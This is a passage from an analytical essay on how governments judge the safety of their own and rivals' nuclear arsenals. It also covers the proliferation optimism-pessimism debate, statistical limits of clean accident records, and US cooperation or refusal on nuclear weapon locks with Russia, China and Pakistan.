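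Bennett offers a stronger reason to think much of the confidence was sincere. Detailed studies of the Cuban missile crisis and of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, revealed risks much higher than top leaders had understood at the time, so those leaders could not have been knowingly hiding the full risks. He adds that some close calls are presumably unknown even to the people involved, and no archive could reveal those.

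India's stray missile is the clearest evidence that incentives shape these judgments. The government told Parliament that the system was safe, but later told a court that the launch could have led to war.

Incentives can lead officials to praise a foreign arsenal as well as criticize it. In 2009 American leaders publicly vouched for Pakistan's weapons when they needed its army's help. Incentives can therefore explain both kinds of public statement, but not why officials with nothing to gain still think better of their own side. Outside the United States, it is also hard to know whether officials believe what they say in public. Much of the British system is secret, France keeps some nuclear weapons records closed permanently, and neither China nor Pakistan has published internal memos like Brown's.

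### Crediting ourselves, blaming them

Experts interviewed by Chatham House thought overconfidence may be a problem among people in key nuclear positions. Chatham House adds that the degree varies greatly from person to person, and cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts are often highly overconfident when they predict events. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions every day and adjust, nuclear officials have very few outcomes to check against, so their confidence can stay too high for an entire career.

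The illusion of control is a tendency to overestimate one's influence over outcomes that depend partly on chance. Power may strengthen it. Chatham House reports research in which people who felt powerful, or only recalled feeling powerful, trusted their intuition more. It links this to Kennedy's military advisers in October 1962, who pressed for an invasion of Cuba because they were sure they could overpower the Cuban forces. They underestimated how many Soviet troops were there.

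In a study by Aiyer and colleagues, participants held a doctor more responsible for the decision to operate after a success (5.88 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.23), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is only a small piece of evidence, but if people readily credit a good result to whoever was in charge, a peaceful end to a crisis will look like good management even when luck played a large part. Pelopidas criticizes France for remembering the Cuban missile crisis this way. The participants were judging a stranger, though, so the effect doesn't require national pride.

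Rivalry affects how people explain failures. Jervis proposed that we overestimate our influence on another state when it behaves as we would like, and that when it behaves badly, we blame its nature and overlook what it may be reacting to. Explanations of nuclear mishaps often divide in a similar way. The Pentagon blamed a cheap chip and a badly designed message for its false alarms of 1980. India first blamed a technical malfunction for its missile launch, while Pakistan's ministry blamed "systemic loopholes" in India. India later blamed three officers instead, which still did not fault the system itself.

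The Pentagon official who hoped in 1980 that the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do" probably held this kind of unexamined belief. Odom is a clearer example, because he treated Brezhnev's alarm as propaganda even though he had received alarming calls and described one as "very chilling". Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield on why this is so hard to avoid. You know that you mean the other side no harm, so you "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". But Tertrais rated French submarine controls above those of the United States, an ally, so rivalry between enemies cannot fully explain the bias.

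Americans do not simply trust their own country most with nuclear weapons. In a survey of 1,148 adults in the autumn of 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 49 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the United States having them, compared with 30 percent for both Britain and France. The share was 84 percent for North Korea, 80 for Russia, 78 for China, 76 for Pakistan, 64 for Israel and 54 for India.

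Americans worry less about their own arsenal than about a rival's, but more about it than about Britain's or France's. Domestic politics may explain part of this. In the same survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. Some Americans may also trust the two allies more because they don't know these countries have nuclear weapons. Mahoning Matters reported another YouGov survey, for The Economist, in which fewer than half of 1,590 Americans knew that Britain and France had them.

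These answers relate only loosely to the confidence gap. YouGov asked about countries possessing the weapons, and someone worried about North Korea is probably thinking of a deliberate attack rather than a fire in a bunker. The public also knows far less than officials do about either side's safeguards. But the survey suggests that people judge an arsenal largely by who owns it.

### Mistaking an accident for a plan

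So far the gap has meant that officials think a rival controls its weapons badly. Jervis proposed an opposite tendency, in which states see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions behind it. They then work out a rational explanation for the policy, even though they know their own government's policies could not be explained that way.

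Jervis's best example is a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s, where agents of both countries behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each grew more suspicious. He says employers and trade unions can make similar mistakes, each imagining that the other takes its orders from headquarters.

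Applied to nuclear weapons, this means that a state may take a rival's accident for a deliberate act. Suppose an officer sees a single missile coming from a rival. He thinks a deliberate attack of this kind would happen once in 500 years. If he expects an accidental launch once in 50 years, the chance that this one is deliberate is

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02) ≈ 1 in 11.

If he believes the rival's assurances and expects an accidental launch only once in 5,000 years, the chance becomes

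0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0002) ≈ 10 in 11.

The more a leader trusts a rival's controls, the more a stray missile looks like an attack. A government that persuades its enemies that its weapons can never go off by mistake therefore makes them more likely to treat an accidental launch as deliberate.

The test launch from Vandenberg in October 1962 could have misled Moscow in this way. Jervis thought Soviet leaders took this view to an extreme and seemed to believe that nothing was accidental. American analysts made a similar error if Podvig is right that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were not meant for a first strike.

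Two cases do not fit the pattern of governments seeing too much central control in their rivals. In 1979 Brezhnev complained that American officers might be acting without their leaders' knowledge, and in 2022 Pakistan's foreign office asked whether "rogue elements" had fired India's missile. Brezhnev had been reading American newspapers, which had reported some of the internal muddle that a foreign government normally cannot see. Outsiders may therefore find an open state disorderly and a secretive one calculating, even if the two are run equally well. Pakistan's only evidence was a strange missile with no warhead, fired in a fairly calm month, and an accident was the obvious explanation.

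Jervis offered his claims as hypotheses and supported them mainly with historical examples, which cannot show how common the mistakes are. He also doubted that statesmen should always try to correct their suspicions, since trusting an aggressor might do more harm than quarrelling needlessly with a peaceful state. But mistaking a single missile on a radar screen for an attack could start a nuclear war.

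## Can a state ever have good grounds to trust its own arsenal more?

A government can distrust a rival for bad reasons and still be right. Officials would probably trust their own controls more even if both sides were equally careful, but sometimes one side really is more careful. Since the early 1980s, scholars have argued about whether new nuclear states deserve more suspicion than old ones. Knopf notes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that the public and the media in most countries assume the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while specialists have long disagreed about whether it is.

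### The case for suspicion

Feaver and Sagan developed the best-known theories of how new nuclear states control their weapons. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) describes the two basic types of control they identified. Under assertive control, political leaders keep direct control of the weapons. Under delegative control, they give lower-ranking commanders both the authority and the ability to fire them. The leaders of a new nuclear state may fear both a surprise attack, which is a reason to delegate, and a coup, which is a reason not to.

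In his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan worries most about the army. He argues that many of the states likely to acquire the bomb have military rulers or weak civilian ones. Officers who run a country have less energy for their military duties, and civilians who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty rather than competence. In both cases, he expects the army to become worse at managing a nuclear force.

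He also expects more accidents. Poor states may be unable to pay for good safety devices. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much weapons-grade uranium that the bomb would always have been on the verge of going off. One inspector thought that a rifle bullet could set it off. States that build bombs in secret also have fewer critics at home and cannot run full tests, which makes it harder to design a safe weapon. South Africa's engineers judged that their first, untested device had "an unqualified design" that could not meet their safety specifications.

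False warnings are more dangerous when rivals are close together, because they have less time to check them. In the bomber era, Washington and Moscow had hours to check a warning. By the 1960s they had about thirty minutes, and their time fell below ten minutes only in the 1970s, after many years of practice. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan had only a few minutes from the start.

Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them may also delegate launch authority. Before the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers of his Special Security Organization control of 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and they could take the loss of all communications as evidence of that. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that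 the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington about it. At another point in the war, someone announced on an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". The Iraqi officers could have made the same mistake.

Sagan's last reason is political unrest, which could lead to fighting near a weapons base, sabotage by unpaid staff or a hasty evacuation of warheads. He mentions a programmer at Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant who reported a virus in the safety computer in 1992. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for finding it.

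Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Iraq never finished its bomb, and South Africa's engineers had found the fault in their device themselves. Russia moved thousands of warheads during the Soviet collapse, the kind of operation Sagan feared, without any known accident. But Iraq did delegate authority over chemical and biological weapons to officers who might have fired them because of a false report.

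*The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) shows the value of civilian checks more clearly. It examines whether armies push for preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. In the United States, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, recommended attacking the Soviet Union in 1954, and Eisenhower refused. India faced a similar choice during Brasstacks, a military exercise in 1986–87 with some 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks near the Pakistani border. A senior associate of General Krishnaswami Sundarji, the army chief, said Sundarji had designed the exercise to provoke Pakistan and so give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. Another general wrote in his memoirs that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, knew nothing of this plan. In January 1987 Gandhi himself considered striking first, but an adviser from the defence ministry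 argued against it and won.

Devin Hagerty, who studied the crisis in detail, disagrees and thinks Brasstacks was a normal exercise that Pakistan misread. If Sagan is right, India's army chief tried to start a war despite firm civilian control, but civilians could still say no. Pakistani prime ministers have had much less say. Benazir Bhutto said the army did not consult her before it ordered the assembly of Pakistan's first nuclear weapon in 1990. Civilian checks are a good reason to trust a state more to avoid deliberate war, but a civilian veto would not stop a warhead from burning in a crash.

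### The case for small arsenals

Waltz began the debate with his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He thought Americans expected lesser nuclear states to control their weapons poorly because they pictured arsenals as large as America's. Such a state might need only ten real weapons and ten dummies, since its enemy would only have to believe that a few might survive an attack, and a state that can hide a few weapons need not fire early on a warning that may be false. Waltz also argued that a country able to build the bomb must have skilled scientists and engineers, and that a country that bought one would have to hire technicians to look after it.

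Waltz was not much worried about military rule, noting that civilian control was far from secure in the Soviet Union, where serving officers sometimes sat in the Politburo, and that China's military and civilian branches of government had merged. He suggested that soldiers may even be more cautious than civilians because they dislike uncertainty. He also asked whom the factions in a civil war would aim their nuclear weapons at. Sagan replied that this considers only deliberate use, and that a firefight at a weapons base could set off an explosion neither faction wanted.

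In 1997 Jordan Seng went further than Waltz, arguing that minor nuclear states actually have advantages in command and control. Feaver disputed this in the same issue of the journal Security Studies. The case for small numbers is easy to put in symbols. If each of *N* warheads has a small yearly chance *p* of a serious accident, the yearly risk for the whole arsenal is about

*N* × *p*.

A state with 150 warheads could have more than sixty times the accident rate per warhead of a state with 10,000 and still have fewer accidents. It also has fewer crews to screen and fewer flights and convoys to run, and its leaders may know every officer in charge of a weapon.

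But Sagan points out that small, simple forces are also more vulnerable to a first strike and less able to carry one out, and he calls the net effect uncertain. A state that fears losing its few weapons may disperse them and give officers more freedom to fire. Waltz's argument is therefore strongest for a state that feels safe enough to leave its weapons in storage, and weaker for one in a crisis.

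Much of the disagreement came from a lack of evidence. Feaver wrote in 1992 that reliable data on command and control in emerging nuclear nations were scarce. In *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* (1996), Karl tried to widen the evidence by testing the competing theories on two little-studied rivalries, between China and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. Sagan lists Karl's later work with that of Waltz and the other optimists. Arceneaux complains that Feaver's and Sagan's theories both rest almost entirely on the American experience, and he interviewed officials from India, Pakistan and South Africa to test his own.

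Sagan and Waltz also need different amounts of evidence to win. The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. But this unfairness applies to every nuclear state, since an accident in an old arsenal would refute Waltz's confidence as thoroughly as one in a new arsenal.

### The same faults at home

Waltz wrote that many Westerners who feared nuclear weapons in the Third World seemed to see its people in the old imperial manner, as "lesser breeds without the law". The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson turned this remark into a systematic argument in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006). He calls the attitude "nuclear orientalism", after Edward Said's term for a Western habit of describing the East as the West's irrational opposite, and finds it among both hawks and doves. Kenneth Adelman, an official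 in the Reagan administration, saw the real danger in "some miserable Third World country". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had campaigned for disarmament for decades, wanted "more responsible countries" to have nuclear weapons to deter such states.

Gusterson applies the usual reasons for distrust to the United States. Critics said that India was too poor to spend money on bombs, but in the 1990s the United States spent 4 percent of its national product on its armed forces while India spent 2.8 percent, and millions of Americans lived in poverty. Critics also said that missiles would cross South Asia too fast for anyone to think, whereas Americans and Russians had half an hour. Gusterson replies that submarines could fire from close to the other side's coast, and that accurate missiles with several warheads each led analysts in the 1980s to fear that both superpowers would have to launch immediately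 or lose their weapons. He also finds the American safety record less comforting than people assume.

The argument could also extend to political checks. President Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. Britain, France and the United States all decided to build the bomb without public debate.

Gusterson is right that these reasons cannot show that the United States is safe and India is not, but two countries can have the same fault to different degrees. Sagan acknowledges that submarines cut the superpowers' warning time to under ten minutes, but he gives more weight to the years of practice they had had by then and to their better radars and satellites. Those sensors allowed American officers to dismiss the false attack of November 1979 within six minutes. A state with a single radar and four minutes' warning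 would have a more serious version of the same problem.

Sagan's argument also holds up against Gusterson's criticism because that criticism applies to people who contrast a safe West with a dangerous East. Sagan built his case on American close calls, and he would worry about new nuclear states even if their difficulties were no greater than America's.

However, anyone who replies that the shared fault is worse on the other side has to show how much worse, with evidence about radars, locks and crews. General remarks about unstable countries aren't enough, but officials often offer nothing more.

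### What a clean record can prove

Every nuclear state can point out that none of its weapons has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The value of such a record depends on its length. If accidental detonations happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

*e*^(−*rn*).

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so a rate higher than

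3/*n*

would make a clean record an unlikely piece of luck. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound.

The table applies the rule to the United States, which has had nuclear weapons for 81 years, and to Pakistan, which tested its first 28 years ago. It is only an illustration, and its warhead numbers are crude averages. Waltz put the American total at about 10,000 in 1981, and the table uses that figure for the whole period. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on estimating the risk of nuclear war, puts the combined total for India and Pakistan at about 300, and the table assigns Pakistan half of that throughout. This overstates Pakistan's average, because it started with far fewer.

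| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Years without an accidental detonation | 81 | 28 |
| Upper bound on the yearly rate | 3.7 percent | 10.7 percent |
| Average number of warheads (assumed) | 10,000 | 150 |
| Warhead-years | 810,000 | 4,200 |
| Upper bound per warhead-year | about 4 in a million | about 700 in a million |

Pakistan's arsenal could be nearly three times as dangerous as the American one by the yearly measure, and nearly two hundred times as dangerous per warhead. These figures compare upper limits on the danger, not estimates of it, and the gaps come only from differences in the length of the two countries' records and the size of their arsenals. In 1973, 28 years after its first bomb, the United States had the same yearly bound as Pakistan, 10.7 percent. By then it had also had the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule.

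Pakistan's record cannot settle the question in either direction. Imagine that each Pakistani warhead is ten times as dangerous as the American upper bound, or 37 in a million per year. Over 4,200 warhead-years, one would expect

4,200 × 0.000037 ≈ 0.16

accidental detonations, so there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing none. If the warheads were only as dangerous as the American bound, the chance would be 98 percent. An observer who thought these two possibilities equally likely should now lean towards the safer one by about 53 to 47. The yearly risk for a whole arsenal gives a different ranking again. With 150 warheads, even the more dangerous ones would carry a risk of about half a percent a year, against 3.7 percent for 10,000 warheads at the American bound. So Pakistan could have much worse warheads and still be less likely to have an accident.

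The calculation makes several false assumptions. It assumes that the yearly risk is constant, but the United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968 and later introduced better warheads, so its early record is weak evidence about its present weapons. It assumes that all warheads are alike, although a sealed bomb on an aircraft faces more hazards than a core in a vault. It also assumes that accidents are independent, although one design fault could affect every warhead of the same type. The result also depends on the starting date. If Pakistan's record began when it assembled its first weapon in 1990, the yearly bound would fall from 10.7 to 8.3 percent. A clean record of this kind does not measure the risk of theft, false warnings or unauthorized launches.

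A short peaceful record can also mislead people about the risk of war. Hagerty concluded in 1998 that international relations theory had no "more ironclad law" than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. The next year India and Pakistan fought for about two months in the mountains near Kargil.

Hellman suggests learning from partial failures as well as final outcomes. No passenger had died on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, until one crashed in July 2000. Concorde had made so few flights that this one crash gave it the worst fatal accident rate of any airliner. A burst tyre had ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel had caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a tank, so engineers could have seen the danger years before anyone died.

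Hellman applies the same method to nuclear war and puts the risk at around 1 percent a year. At that rate, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime. The 66 years without nuclear war that he counts from 1955 rule out only rates above about 4.5 percent, so his lower figure depends on his reading of near misses, which is partly guesswork. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25 percent would not be an unreasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. That is a very small sample. The evidence can also take decades to appear, since outsiders first learned of the order in 2002.

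### Evidence that would justify a gap

A government can show that its arsenal is safer than a rival's only if both states disclose their accidents and near misses and count them in the same way. The counts would have to include cases in which a safeguard failed and something else prevented a disaster. The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents is far from perfect, but Pakistan, India and China have published nothing like it. An American official can use the list to argue that American practice has improved since the 1960s, but not to show that American weapons are safer than Chinese ones.

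Outside inspection would be better still, since a state's own accident count depends on what its officers report, but states have strong reasons to refuse it. Sagan notes that the leaders of new nuclear states, especially military leaders, fear that discussing such details would expose their weaknesses to Washington. A panel of a state's own citizens, with full access and no stake in the weapons, is a reasonable substitute. The Drell panel had most of these advantages in 1990. Such a review may well make a government trust its arsenal less at first, but once the faults are fixed, its confidence is better founded than that of a government that has never looked for them.

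Safeguards need to be described in enough detail to compare what they do. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on command systems in smaller nuclear powers, points out that experts have always accepted that permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, only delay unauthorized use. Simpler locks, or rules that require several people to act together, can also delay it, so a country without permissive action links is not necessarily careless, though people often treat it that way. It would be more useful to ask how many people would have to conspire to fire a weapon, and how long a thief would need to make one work.

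Testing helps engineers judge the risk of accidental detonation. Pakistan claimed only six tests in 1998, so its engineers have much less test data than American designers. An American official therefore has fair grounds for trusting American designs more on this risk, at least while Pakistan's weapons are assembled.

Any comparison must also account for posture, meaning how a state deploys its weapons and when it lets crews use them. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux argues for sorting states by when they give crews the ability to use nuclear weapons rather than whether they do, because every state must eventually hand its weapons to the people who will fire them. Some states give crews this ability in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only late in one. He expects the choice to depend on whether the state faces a stronger conventional army, how serious the domestic threats to its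 government are, and how independent its army is. These factors are distinct from how long the state has had nuclear weapons.

Which of two arsenals is safer can change from week to week. A state that stores its weapons in pieces may have the safer arsenal until it sends them to the front. A government can therefore have good grounds to trust its own controls more than its rival's during a crisis, even if it has none on an ordinary day.

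Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, civilian organisations in charge of the warheads, and weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

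## When did suspicion lead states to help a rival or sign an agreement?

A government that thinks a rival guards its nuclear weapons badly has a selfish reason to help. If a rebellious officer fires a missile or thieves steal a warhead, the government's own country may be hit. But suspicion also makes helping harder, because an engineer who explains how to protect a warhead reveals something about how warheads work.

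In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about whether to help another nuclear state. The United States shared the basic technology of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. It withheld help from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. From 1994 to 2007 it exchanged information with Russia about warhead safety. Hostility alone cannot explain these choices, because the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous enemy in 1962 than Pakistan was forty years later.

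### Why some locks are easier to share

Ding's explanation starts with the kinds of knowledge the technology requires. Engineers can write down some of what they know, such as the principle that a weapon should not arm until someone enters a code. Other knowledge is tacit, which people acquire by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already knows how. A simple lock that soldiers attach to a finished weapon needs little tacit knowledge. An integrated lock sits deep inside the warhead, among the parts that arm and fire it, so a thief cannot easily bypass it. To fit one to a foreign warhead, engineers from both countries might have to work together for years, and each side would learn about the other's designs.

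A state can therefore share a basic device even with an enemy, because a conversation or a published speech may be enough. Sharing an integrated device requires trust, which takes time to build.

There are three alternative explanations for why a state might withhold help. Help might spread knowledge useful for making weapons, or seem to reward a country for acquiring them. Better safeguards might encourage the recipient to adopt a riskier posture. Politicians who approve the help might also suffer politically if opponents at home accuse them of assisting an enemy.

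The recipient also worries that foreign hardware might contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let the supplier disable or locate the weapon. The recipient could take the device apart to look for one, but designers build good integrated locks to resist disassembly. Accepting only the idea for a lock is safer, because the recipient's engineers know what is in a lock they build themselves.

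### An idea for Moscow

Permissive action links were new in the early 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American controls in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, so Soviet officials could learn of them too.

Suspicion helped in this case because American officials had reason to worry that a Soviet officer might fire without orders, and the Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks before. They also gave away very little, since the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs and learning that a code could keep a weapon from arming did not help it build more. No treaty prohibited this either, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968.

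Washington could give Moscow the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons, but officers in each country still had to be willing to fit the locks and use them properly. The Joint Chiefs had themselves argued against locks on American weapons.

### Russia after the Soviet collapse

Washington set up the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to help Russia and other former Soviet states secure their weapons, materials and experts after 1991. The American weapons laboratories also began working directly with the Russian institutes that had designed the Soviet warheads. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992, two years before the warhead safety exchange began (Hecker 2026).

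That sequence fits Ding's argument. The two countries' scientists also met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so American officials had less reason to fear that talking about safety would teach the Russians to build better bombs.

Russian poverty also favoured cooperation, alongside American fear of theft. In the 1990s the Russian institutes could hardly pay their staff, and some turned to making medical devices and superconductors to keep people employed. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, credit the American programmes with reducing the dangers from scattered weapons, poorly guarded bomb material and underemployed scientists. Hecker helped to lead this work, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

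Suspicion limited what the two sides could do even in this most successful case. In 2011 Russia still kept American staff away from some warhead sites, so the United States was helping to protect an arsenal it could only partly see.

### China's unanswered request

About ten years before Ding's China case begins, Chinese specialists at Lop Nur told Harold Agnew, who was visiting, that they wanted American help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Agnew took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials refused because they thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help, and Agnew considered the refusal very short-sighted.

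The legal argument looks weak in China's case. The treaty bars its nuclear members from helping any "non-nuclear-weapon state" make or acquire nuclear weapons, but China tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty counts any country that did so before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. A lock is also not a weapon. Officials may have preferred a legal reason for a decision they would have made anyway.

The next opening came in 1994, when Hecker went to China. He had watched Russia struggle to protect its bomb material and feared that China might be in similar trouble. He did find safety and security practices "lax or non-existent" at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. But he saw nothing like Russia's turmoil, and he came to think that years of isolation and a lack of expertise had caused the weaknesses.

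That spring, in a paper for the Energy Department, Los Alamos gave its impression that Chinese designers had concentrated on making their warheads reliable and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. The Americans based this judgment on conversations and visits, and had not inspected a weapon. They also suspected that Russia might by then have helped China with locks.

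In October Hecker returned with four colleagues, and his Chinese hosts said they were especially interested in working together on warhead safety. He put it on his list of topics for Washington, along with basic science, which he called the best place to start building trust. The State Department narrowed the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies then supervised the laboratories' contacts, because most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

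As American agencies took control, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists, who knew most about the warheads that worried it. Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged Agnew's visit, had foreseen this. He had advised Hecker that a visiting scientist could deal directly with the academy that designed China's warheads, but an official would have to go through the military. He wrote that there should be "no mixing". The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration, held at the civilian institute in June 1998, of how to guard and account for nuclear material.

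In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. It also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, a claim that independent experts disputed, according to Brandt and Hecker. China's weapons scientists then broke off direct contact with the American laboratories.

American suspicion had some basis. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, whose members included the physicist Sidney Drell, found that China had obtained secret American warhead information by espionage. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Hecker complains that the government ignored this advice.

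Hecker also tells a story that sceptics could use against him. During his October 1994 visit, Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week without telling him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose book Hecker cites, reports that its purpose was to prove principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. But the scientists' explanation was partly true. In July 1996 China claimed it had demonstrated insensitive high explosive in a nuclear test. It had improved the safety of its designs without American help, using the tests that Washington was trying to end.

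After relations improved in 2003, both laboratories wanted to resume work. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's warhead development, asked for a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for American warheads, could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not the claim of mutual benefit. Hecker's Chinese friends told him that Qian would not give way because ordinary Chinese people had believed the Cox report, and the country's weapons pioneers felt humiliated when even relatives thought they had copied their work. The American belief that China steals technology had therefore hurt the Chinese scientists whom Washington would have needed for any talks on warhead safety.

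In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits to persuade them to take it seriously. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. Hecker believes that such work greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. But he admits in the same paper that he is not sure how much of the work the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans had lost their direct connection to it, which makes his claim about all sites less reliable.

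The fear of espionage and the political damage at home explain the break of 1999 better than the complexity of the locks, which Ding emphasises. Hecker, like Ding, thought that scientists had to build trust before they could discuss warheads, and he planned the programme in that order. But American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting each other since 1978, and by 1990 Los Alamos staff had toured Lop Nur and other sites of the weapons programme. Trust had grown between the scientists but not between their governments, and twenty years of contact did not protect the cooperation from a political scandal.

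Official contact has not recovered. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that competition between the two countries has derailed their official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI held an unofficial meeting of experts at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### The case against a lock for Pakistan

Washington had stronger reasons to refuse help to Pakistan than to China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so the legal objection had more force. American officials could also fear that help so soon after Pakistan's tests of May 1998 would look like a reward. American and Pakistani weapons scientists also lacked the long record of visits that linked Los Alamos with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, so on Ding's account they had little basis for joint work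 on an integrated lock.

Pakistan, in turn, had reason to suspect a backdoor in American electronics. Its officers relied on secrecy to protect their warheads and feared an American raid, so putting those electronics inside the warheads would have been a large risk. Installation would also have been a problem, because American engineers would see the warhead if they did the work, and Pakistanis lacked the tacit knowledge to do it alone. Enemies could share an idea without these difficulties, as they did in 1962.

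The fear of a riskier posture also applies more to Pakistan than to the other countries, because Pakistan apparently keeps its weapons in pieces in peacetime. Suppose a state keeps 20 assembled weapons outside secure storage, and the yearly chance of an unauthorized firing is *u* for each. A lock that cuts this chance to a fifth reduces the total from 20*u* to

20 × *u*/5 = 4*u*.

If the lock makes leaders so confident that they send out 100 weapons instead of 20, the total returns to 20*u*, its level without the lock. A lock also doesn't protect against fires or crashes, so the danger from those would be five times as high as before. These numbers are invented, and Pakistan might have kept its weapons in storage anyway. But under assumptions like these, a state that sincerely wanted to make a rival's weapons safer could be justified in withholding the lock.

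Pakistan then made its own arrangements, and no foreigner can check how good they are. Washington wanted better locks on Pakistani weapons out of suspicion, but mutual suspicion kept the two governments from installing them together.

### Agreements that leave each side to judge itself

Two states must trust each other with secrets to share an integrated lock, but an agreement about accidents can require much less trust. The first such agreement, in 1963, set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the lack of quick communication alarmed both governments. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed several measures against accidental war to a disarmament conference. It offered to adopt them together or one at a time, whereas the Soviet Union had treated its own proposals as parts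 of a larger disarmament programme. The United States also suggested that there was no need to list in advance the situations in which a leader might use the link.

The hotline does not let either government check anything. Each decides when to use it and what to write, and an attacker might also use it to claim that a launch was a mistake. Even so, a message can be worth something. Let *h* be the chance that an innocent government would send a reassuring message after an accident, and *d* the chance that an attacker would send the same one. The odds that the launch is deliberate should then change to

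old odds × *d*/*h*.

States set up the hotline because they were suspicious of each other, but too much suspicion would make it useless. Suppose an officer puts the odds that a stray missile was launched deliberately at 1 to 10, and then the other government sends a hotline message saying the launch was an accident. If he thinks an innocent government would send that message nine times in ten and an attacker three times in ten, the odds fall to 1 to 30. If he thinks an attacker would be just as likely to send it, the odds stay at 1 to 10.

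Eight years later the two governments signed an agreement specifically about accidents. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where early discussions revealed "a degree of mutual concern", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after an incident and another on improving the hotline. The two countries signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971.

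In the agreement's first article, each side promises to maintain and improve its controls against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary". A state that thinks its controls are already excellent can therefore change nothing and still comply, and its rival has no right to inspect them or to complain that they are poor.

The other articles cover what each side must tell the other. Each side must immediately report any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and must try to make the weapon harmless. It must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems and signs of interference with them. But these duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that knows about the event decides whether it could. Each side must also announce in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond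 its own territory in the other's direction, whether or not it sees a danger.

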